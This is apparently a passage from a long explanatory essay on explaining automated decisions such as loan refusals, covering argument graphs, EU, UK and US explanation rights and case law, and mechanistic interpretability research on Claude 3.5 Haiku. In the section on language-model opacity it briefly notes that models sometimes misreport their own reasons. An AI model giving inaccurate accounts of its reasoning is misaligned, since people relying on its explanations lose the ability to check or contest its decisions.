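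In Leonelli's hypothetical example, a language model reads a benefit applicant's file and reports that the applicant is unemployed but may have a regular income. The Bayesian network gives this combination a low probability, so the language model goes back to the evidence on income, such as bank statements, and finds no regular income. The network then calculates a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible, along with a probability for each condition. An applicant who is turned down can dispute a particular entry, such as the record of their contributions.

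The language model's reading would count as evidence rather than fact, so one confident misreading would not decide the case. Suppose the Bayesian network puts the chance that an unemployed applicant has a regular income at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the language model reports that the applicant has one. If that report is four times as likely when there is an income as when there isn't, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

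The figure of four is hard to justify because, Leonelli says, nobody has a sound way to turn a language model's confidence into the numbers a Bayesian network needs. The language model may also miss the sentence that matters, in which case the network's calculation leaves out that fact. These are open research problems, and Leonelli does not present the design as a finished system.

Arguments seem to suit many legal decisions better than probabilities do. Under most benefit rules a person is either eligible or not, so an official who receives a probability of 0.87 still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. New exceptions are also easier to add to an argument graph. An applicant can attack the rule about career breaks by pointing out that the break was parental leave, even if nobody anticipated this exception. If a Bayesian network had no variable for the type of break, the institution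 would first have to add one. But if the bank wants to predict repayment, probabilities are the natural tool.

### Who writes the rules

A benefits law that Prakken discusses let people apply late if they had a "reasonable excuse". To make this something a computer system could calculate, its designers decided that anyone up to seven days late had a reasonable excuse and that nobody else did. A person who applied two weeks late because they were in hospital would have been refused. The system applied the rule perfectly, but the designers had made the rule, and deciding what counts as reasonable is ultimately a judge's job.

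An advantage of an argument graph is that it can represent several readings of the same words. Suppose a court has accepted illness as an excuse, and a new applicant was late because their child was ill. A lawyer could argue that the cases are alike because both people had an urgent reason outside their control, or that they differ because the new applicant was not ill. Lawyers would then argue about whether family life outweighs the agency's interest in handling applications efficiently. Researchers have built programs that represent all of these arguments.

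The programs have mostly stayed in the laboratory because people have to supply their knowledge, and it has proved very hard to write down large amounts of expert knowledge and common sense in a form that a computer can use. This problem is called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. People can write rules about the dates and amounts in a tax return, but nobody has managed to do the same on a large scale for empathy or a sense of fairness. As a result, systems with hand-written knowledge have succeeded mainly in small, specialised areas.

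The Dutch police could write rules for fraud complaints because the law defines fraud. But no law says which web shops are fraudulent, so the analysts who decide this rely on experience. Odekerken models their work as a comparison with earlier decisions about similar shops. A shop owner can still contest whether the earlier shops were similar, but the comparison leaves open whether the earlier decisions were right.

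### Who sets the scores

The numbers in a graph can matter as much as the arguments. Each row of this table changes one thing in the worked example.

| Change | "Refuse" before the challenge | "Refuse" after the challenge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.38 | Loan |
| The argument about parental leave scores 0.4 instead of 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.53 | Refusal |
| "Refuse" starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.68 | Refusal |
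| The bank adds "gaps in employment are a bad sign" (0.6), and the applicant attacks only the original argument | 0.77 | 0.66 | Refusal |

If the bank sets the scores, it can make almost any objection fail. The high starting score is especially troubling because it amounts to deciding the case before considering the arguments, and in the more accurate versions of argumentative language models, the model sets that score. The last row shows a weakness of the DF-QuAD formula, which counts "gaps in employment are a bad sign" and "interrupted work predicts default" as two separate reasons, though they mean much the same thing. Someone who wanted to protect a decision could repeat the same point in different words, and the applicant would have to attack every version.

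These problems are at least visible. An applicant who sees the graph can object to the starting score or point out the repetition, and a regulator could require every case to start at 0.5. Nobody would know where to look for such problems in a network with billions of parameters.

Scores don't suit every argument. A bank could use data on past loans to estimate how strongly interrupted work predicts default. But if the law forbids the bank to count parental leave, that argument should be excluded entirely when the interruption was parental leave, not just weakened. The bank could arrange this by giving legal prohibitions a score of 1, but someone would first have to establish that the law does prohibit counting the leave.

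### Whether the language model is still opaque

When a language model supplies the arguments and scores, the graph faithfully explains only the last step, from the arguments to the verdict. Nobody can say why the model wrote those arguments or chose a score of 0.6, and asking it would not settle the question, since models sometimes misreport their reasons.

In many cases the source of an argument doesn't matter to the applicant. If the graph includes the argument that interrupted work predicts default, the applicant can attack it whether it came from a banker, a committee or a language model.

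It does matter if the model treats people differently. Suppose it writes a new graph for each applicant, and gives "interrupted work predicts default" a score of 0.6 for people who took parental leave but 0.3 for people who took a year off to travel. If everything else matches the worked example, the travellers end up at exactly 0.5 and get their loans, while the parents end up at 0.65 and don't. Each graph looks reasonable on its own, so only a comparison between cases would expose the difference, as with the bank that refused 80 of 100 applicants who had taken leave.

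General graphs like those of Dejl and colleagues largely solve this problem, because the scores are fixed before anyone applies. Experts can also read the whole graph in advance and remove bad arguments. How the language model reads each file remains opaque, though, and the example of the tumour in the thalamus shows that it can misread a file even when the arguments are right. Applicants should therefore see the facts that the model extracted, and the police tool already asks people to confirm theirs.

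Prakken favours a division of labour of this kind, in which decisions would be computed from hand-checked rules and a language model would translate between the rules and ordinary language. The model could also help to write the rules by extracting them from statutes and court decisions. Experts would then have to check the rules instead of composing them, which is usually quicker.

Leofante and colleagues concede that a complete system of this kind will need considerable engineering work. The experiments so far measured whether the outputs were correct, but did not test whether real applicants, shown a graph, could find the weak argument and defeat it.

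### Checking an argument without understanding its author

Mathematics offers the best evidence that one can trust an argument from an opaque source. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its AI systems of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain tasks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about quantum computing. That proof also passed Lean's checks, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it.

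To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The same rules apply whether the author was a mathematician or a network with a trillion parameters. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is far less work than checking a long proof, and they don't need to know how the author found the proof.

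An opaque model can still produce arguments that others can check, which is a strong point in favour of computing decisions from explicit arguments. If a language model wrote a refusal as a series of steps from the bank's rules and the facts in the applicant's file, a program could check every step without anyone looking inside the model.

Such a check would establish only that the refusal follows from its premises. Mathematicians agree on their axioms before they start, so most disputes about a proof are about whether its steps are valid, but legal disputes are mainly about the premises. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list the kinds of questions a judge would have to answer before relying on a premise like "the bank may not count parental leave against a borrower". Was the law in force when the bank decided? Does a more specific law on lending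 take priority over a general one on parental leave? Does a constitution or an international treaty override both? If the law forbids only "unreasonable" disadvantages, is 10 points unreasonable? Two competent judges might disagree about the last question, and no program could show that one of them had made a logical mistake.

Unlike a mathematical theorem, which still follows when more axioms are added, a legal conclusion can fail when someone adds a premise. For example, a refusal that follows from the bank's rules may no longer follow once the applicant mentions parental leave, even though everything the bank said is still true. Checking the bank's argument therefore settles the matter only for the objections raised so far.

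Finally, a judge has to rule even when the evidence is inconclusive. Legal systems therefore have rules on the burden of proof, which determine who loses if a fact remains uncertain. Linna and Linna note that these rules can be complex and are often unwritten. An argument graph contains such a rule whether or not its designers intended one. A claim succeeds only above 0.5, so a claim that starts at 0.5 fails if neither side offers an argument or both sides are equally strong. In either case, a bank would grant a loan if it asked its system "should we refuse?" and refuse the loan if it asked "should we lend?"

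## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States require lenders to give applicants some information about a refusal, though no law requires a bank to compute its decisions from explicit arguments. In 2025 the EU's highest court spelled out what an explanation has to contain.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people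 can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, if it makes automated decisions of this kind, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. The recital is part of the preamble and not binding on its own, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

### The refused phone contract

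The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. That decision was final, and the City Council of Vienna had to enforce it. But the council decided that the company had already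 done its duty, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK then sued the council.

The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of what the company had to hand over:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

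The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

A bank that uses a scorecard could satisfy most of this list by sending the applicant the completed card. The equivalent for a large network would be a formula with billions of parameters.

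The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information counts as "meaningful" and whether it must be enough for people to contest the decision and check that the information is true. It also asked what happens if the information includes trade secrets or data about other people.

### What the court said an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union first compared the wording of Article 15 in different languages. The Dutch version requires useful information and the Romanian version relevant information, while the German and English words can mean both easy to understand and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible.

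The court then reasoned that people need information about an automated decision mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest it. They cannot fully use those rights without first understanding the reasons for the decision. The court concluded that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

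The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. Even a clear, plausible account of why banks usually refuse people like the applicant would not meet this test.

Disclosing the algorithm would not meet the requirement either. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A printout of every multiplication in the network would therefore fail, and the expert's formula would not have been enough by itself. The court cited guidelines by European data protection authorities, under which organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria for a decision, but do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

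In this respect, the judgment requires less explanation of an opaque model than the expert did. But it holds that an organisation still has a duty to explain when the operations are complex, so a bank cannot answer the applicant by saying that nobody understands the network.

For credit profiles, the court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which may or may not help people in practice. The court said only that a national judge "could" accept one, so a bank that relies on such explanations has some legal support but no guarantee that a judge will accept them.

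The Court of Justice's ruling is less favourable to applicants on checking. People have a right to see the personal data that the organisation used and to check that it is correct. If the Vienna court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had reported a good result to CK while the phone operator had relied on a bad one, the company also had to explain the difference. But the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a year of other people's scores.

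### Trade secrets

As a general rule, Austrian law denied people a right of access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or protected data about other people must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it.

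If the bank claimed that its network was a trade secret, it could no longer use this claim to refuse the applicant any explanation, but it could perhaps withhold the network's parameters. This would matter little to the applicant, who couldn't use the parameters. Withholding a list of the factors behind the decision would matter more, because the applicant might find one to challenge, such as parental leave.

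This procedure deals well with secrecy, but it doesn't help with opacity caused by a network's size, because a judge who receives the network under a confidentiality order cannot understand it any better than the applicant can.

Enforcing the right to an explanation in court is also slow. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court had found that CK was entitled to more information, and the dispute still had to go back to Vienna. Few people seeking a phone contract or a loan would be willing or able to wait that long.

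### When a score is already a decision

CK's claim was against Dun & Bradstreet, rather than the phone operator that had turned her down, because of an earlier ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. That ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused someone credit after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely they were to meet their payment commitments. The person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

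If the court had accepted this, the agency would have owed applicants no explanation because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court avoided this outcome by interpreting "decision" broadly. Calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

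The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the result. If the bank buys scores from a supplier's neural network and an employee follows nearly all of them, each score may still count as a decision. But the court did not say what percentage of scores an employee must follow for the bank to be drawing "strongly" on them. Overruling one score in three might be enough to take the decision outside Article 22, while overruling one in a hundred probably is not.

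The court sent the case back to Germany, where the Wiesbaden court had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

### Two newer rights

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a human review. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing, their right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

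These rules apply from 20 November 2026, so the loan applicant can use them if the bank refused the loan in December. But the directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, not mortgages. Directives also take effect through national laws, so someone whose country is late in passing one generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private bank.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to decisions based on the output of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. A person who considers such a decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it adds little for consumer loans.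 It would matter more to someone rejected for a job by a manager who had read a model's assessment, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover that decision.

The table sets these rights beside the British and American rules.

| Rule | Who may ask | What triggers it | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the data is about | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied |
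| GDPR, Article 22 | The same person | The same kind of decision, if a contract or consent permits it | Human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer who applies for credit | Any automated processing in the credit assessment | An explanation, a chance to comment, a human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who considers the decision harmful | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
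| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The person the data is about | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | An applicant for credit | A refusal, with or without automation | The specific principal reasons |

### What the omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the digital omnibus to simplify many of the EU's digital laws. According to the National Law Review, the part on the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

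The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right has existed since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Chapter III. If that article does not apply yet, Article 86 may not cover any systems until December 2027, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before then.

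The changes to the GDPR are still proposals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. Under the proposal, a bank could also have called an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member state governments seem to have resisted. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early 2026 draft from the Council, which represents them, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

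On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its position, but that negotiations could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own. The text that the court interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet* therefore remains the law and is unlikely to change before 2027.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

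Britain has already made the kind of change the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, and the new rules have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most of their significant decisions about people without relying on one of three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must provide safeguards, which include giving people information about the decisions that affect them and letting them contest those decisions.

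"Information about decisions" is vaguer than "procedure and principles actually applied". British applicants also keep the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". UK courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* when interpreting that phrase, but the judgment does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

The American duty is older and applies whether or not a decision is automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards, or a failure to reach the required score, is not specific enough under the regulation. The official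 commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered, so American law, like EU law, requires a faithful explanation. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, said in a circular that the law does not permit lenders to use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick the closest item on the regulation's sample checklist if it was not the real reason.

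The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. That may affect how actively it enforces the rule, but the duty to give reasons comes from an Act of Congress, which an agency cannot withdraw.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequately informing them. The fine is the largest recent penalty for automated decisions, but it has little to do with opacity.

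According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily if they suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says Uber broke the prohibition on fully automated decisions and did not tell drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped both practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

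The two sides disagree about human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. Both statements could be true if employees reviewed cases only after the system had blocked the account.

A rule that deactivates drivers below a certain rating is as easy to understand as the loan scorecard, but it would still have broken the law if no human was involved and no exception applied. So a bank is still subject to Article 22 if it replaces its network with a readable model, and explaining the network well is not enough to comply.

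The drivers' case was also slow: CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and the fine came six years later. A fine goes to the state and does not by itself repay drivers for lost income.

### What the bank can tell the applicant

Suppose the bank is in an EU country that has put the Consumer Credit Directive into national law. Its network refuses the loan in December 2026 with no employee involved, and the applicant asks why.

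The bank can easily meet several of its duties. It can give the applicant a copy of their file, tell them that a network made the decision, and let them comment. It can also provide a real human review. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the network, because they can set its output aside and assess the application using the old scorecard or any other rules the bank is willing to defend. If they only confirm that the network's output was a refusal, the applicant has little reason to consider it a review.

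The explanation is harder. The bank might consider these answers:

| Answer | Would it be enough? |
| --- | --- |
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | No. It contains no logic, and US law rejects this kind of answer explicitly. |
| A file with all the network's parameters | No. The Court of Justice has ruled that a complex formula is not an explanation. |
| "Our network is right in 92% of cases." | No. It describes the system's record and not how it used the applicant's data. |
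| "We used your income, debts and employment history. Without the career break, the network would have approved the loan." | Possibly, in the EU. In the US, the career break would also have to be a principal reason. |

Only the last answer might meet the legal requirement. The bank can give that answer even if its model is opaque, because it only has to rerun the network without the break. A judge who follows the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* could find this sufficient.

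A stricter judge could ask for the "principles" that the court also mentioned. For the scorecard, the principle is that every career break deducts 10 points. The bank does not know whether its network has any principle about career breaks. The network may subtract a little for every gap in employment, or it may subtract points only when a gap is combined with a short time in the current job. The counterfactual is the same in both cases. To tell the judge which it is, the bank would have to learn more about the network than a single rerun can show.

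The American duty requires the bank to name the principal reasons for its decision, which means ranking the factors by how much they contributed. This is easy with the scorecard, where the applicant lost 24 points for debt and 10 for the career break. A network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the bank has to use a separate method to estimate how much each one contributed. If that method is wrong, the notice is wrong too, even if the bank acted in good faith.

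*Dun & Bradstreet* does not prohibit organisations from using opaque models. But since complexity is no excuse, a bank that could not explain its refusals at all would break the law every time an applicant asked for an explanation. Under the GDPR, violations of people's rights can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, this would amount to a ban on using such a model for automated refusals, provided that applicants ask for explanations and authorities act on their complaints. CK's experience gives some reason to doubt that authorities will act.

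### Reasons that justify nothing

A bank can comply with all of these rules without showing that its decision was right. It could explain the refusal by writing that the career break made the difference. Article 15 does not require it to say why a career break should count, or why parental leave should be treated as one. Górski called this gap a regulatory fiction.

Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose its reasons for refusing a loan but does not need to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car must disclose that reason, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's age has to do with creditworthiness.

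This matters in the loan case because Regulation B also forbids lenders to use assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children and lose income as a result. Suppose the network has learned that people who took parental leave once often take it again, and lowers their scores for that reason. That appears to be the inference the regulation prohibits, but the notice may list only "gap in employment". The applicant would then know which factor counted but not the reason it counted, and that reason is what would make the refusal unlawful.

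The right to contest a decision has a similar weakness. Article 22 requires the bank to let the applicant object, but it sets no standard for judging the objection and does not oblige the bank to answer with reasons.

Public bodies usually have a stronger duty to explain their decisions. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for theirs, and many countries impose a similar duty on their own agencies. French law lets people ask an agency which data it used and which factors its algorithm applied to their situation, along with any weights. In 2018 the French Constitutional Council added that an agency must be able to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm worked in a person's case. It also held that an agency may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.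 A neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, but an agency using one would still struggle to give the detailed explanation.

Juries often give no reasons for their verdicts, so courts have dealt with opaque decision-makers before. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this practice, provided that the accused can understand why the jury convicted him. The indictment and precise questions to the jury can make that possible. Mr Taxquet had been convicted of murder after the jury answered a few brief questions, worded identically for all eight defendants, and the court found that his trial had been unfair. The condition resembles the one in *Dun & Bradstreet*, since both allow the decision-maker's internal reasoning to remain unknown if the person still learns enough to understand the result.

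For a private bank, the strongest requirement to justify a decision comes from discrimination law. EU rules on access to goods and services prohibit practices that look neutral but put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The bank in the example refused 80 of 100 applicants who had taken parental leave and 30 of 100 who had not. If 75 of the first group and 40 of the second were women, and the network refused men and women in each group at the same rate, it would refuse 72 of 115 women (63%) and 38 of 85 men (45%). The applicant could use figures like these to argue that the bank must justify the practice.

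The bank's test results would show that the network predicts repayment, which is a legitimate aim, but not that it needs to count parental leave to do so. To prove that need, the bank could train a second network without this information and compare the two, making sure that the second network's data does not reveal the leave through employment dates.

Opacity can shift the burden of proof to the company. In a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, employees could not tell how the company had calculated their pay supplements. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. This reasoning would also fit a neural network used for lending decisions fairly well.

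The applicant still needs the figures that the bank holds. In *Meister* (2012), about a woman whom a company had twice turned down for a job, the Court of Justice held that rejected candidates have no right to learn whom the employer hired instead. It added that a national court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether there are grounds to presume discrimination.

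## How much of a network's inner working researchers can read

The bank can rerun its network without the career break to learn whether the break made a difference, but to learn how the network used it, someone has to look inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's computation from its parts. Their work is the most direct test of Lee's premise that no short sequence of steps describes how a large network reaches a decision. They look for parts that represent something a person can name, and then for the few parts that mattered to a particular output, rather than following every multiplication.

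### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process it at each token. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and researchers collect the texts that make this number large. If a neuron responded only to mentions of parental leave, they could label it and track its activation in the applicant's case.

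Many neurons responded to more than one kind of thing. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. An invented example with two neurons and three facts shows how this could work.

| Fact in the file | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
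| --- | --- | --- |
| Parental leave | 1 | 0 |
| Overdraft | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Second job | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three facts, so no single label fits it. But a later unit can still detect parental leave by multiplying the two activations by 1 and 0 and adding the results, which gives 1 for parental leave and −0.5 for each of the other two facts. Multiplying by −0.5 and 0.87 detects the overdraft in the same way. This works as long as the facts seldom occur together. If a file contains both parental leave and an overdraft, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each calculation gives about 0.5 instead of 1.

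### Sparse features

If networks spread concepts over neurons like this, researchers have to separate them again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at the AI company Anthropic by training a second network to imitate a language model's layers of neurons. The units of this second network are called sparse features, and they are not the same thing as the inputs that a feature attribution scores. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

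imitation error + penalty for active features

The imitation error is the squared difference between the outputs of the original neurons and those of the imitation. The penalty rises with the number and strength of the features active at once, so training favours features that each cover something specific. People then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its average error was about 22%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced all the neurons with an imitation. The altered model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or its confidence was above 80%.

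Even that was probably an improvement on older tools. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of these, a sparse autoencoder, at a single layer usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power.

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows which features led to one particular output. To draw one, the researchers run a prompt through the original model and record which features are active. They add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the imitation and the original, and they hold the attention layers' behaviour fixed. Each feature's input is then a simple sum, in which every earlier feature contributes

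its activation × the strength of the connection

This has the same form as a line on the loan scorecard. But even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that had little influence on the output. Hundreds of features often remain, and a researcher sorts them by hand into groups with related meanings.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph contained these steps:

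1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. Both groups together activated features for saying "Austin".

A shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside these steps.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested each step in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named another state's capital. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

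In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

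So a short sequence of steps can describe, at least roughly, how a large network reached an output. This is a counterexample to Lee's premise if the premise covers every output and allows approximate descriptions. But it is an easy case, because the answer is one word and anyone could have guessed the steps in advance and known what to look for.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they said that even these captured only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

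Ameisen and colleagues measured the trade-off between length and accuracy that Lee's argument depends on. Their completeness score is the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that comes from known parts of the graph, rather than from error nodes or parts the program has removed. A node is usually a feature. The results for one prompt about an acronym were as follows.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
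| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with a few dozen nodes, about the size at which Lee thinks people start to struggle, accounts for more than half of the computation by this measure, so it is partly accurate. A stricter score counts only unbroken chains from the prompt to the output. For the largest imitation of the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for the stricter score.

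These scores measure how much of the imitation has a label, and the original model may work differently. The researchers checked this by switching off one feature in the original and measuring how much others changed. The graphs ranked the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. But their predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

The method holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. That gap would matter a great deal for a loan file. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and given three years to choose from, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marked option B as correct, but it did not show how the model determined this. A graph of the loan refusal could likewise trace "refuse" to a line about employment without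 showing why that line affected the decision.

The graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to notice which features did not activate. Similarly, a model might refuse a loan because nothing in the applicant's file activated a feature for reliable borrowers.

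Labels can be wrong too. While studying how the models add two numbers, the researchers found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. From sample texts alone, they had thought it was a feature for any sum that ends in 5. They were able to correct the mistake by running every possible sum of two-digit numbers, which can't be done with loan files. In the loan case, a similar mistake could decide the outcome. A feature labelled "long absence from work" might respond only to parental leave, which the law may treat very differently from other long absences.

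Finally, a network may contain concepts that no imitation has picked up. *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggested that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find and compared them to dark matter.

### New tools, and a return to neurons

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) soon made the method available to outsiders by introducing a public program that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated and extended the work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, discussing the results, compared the field to biology because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms it studies.

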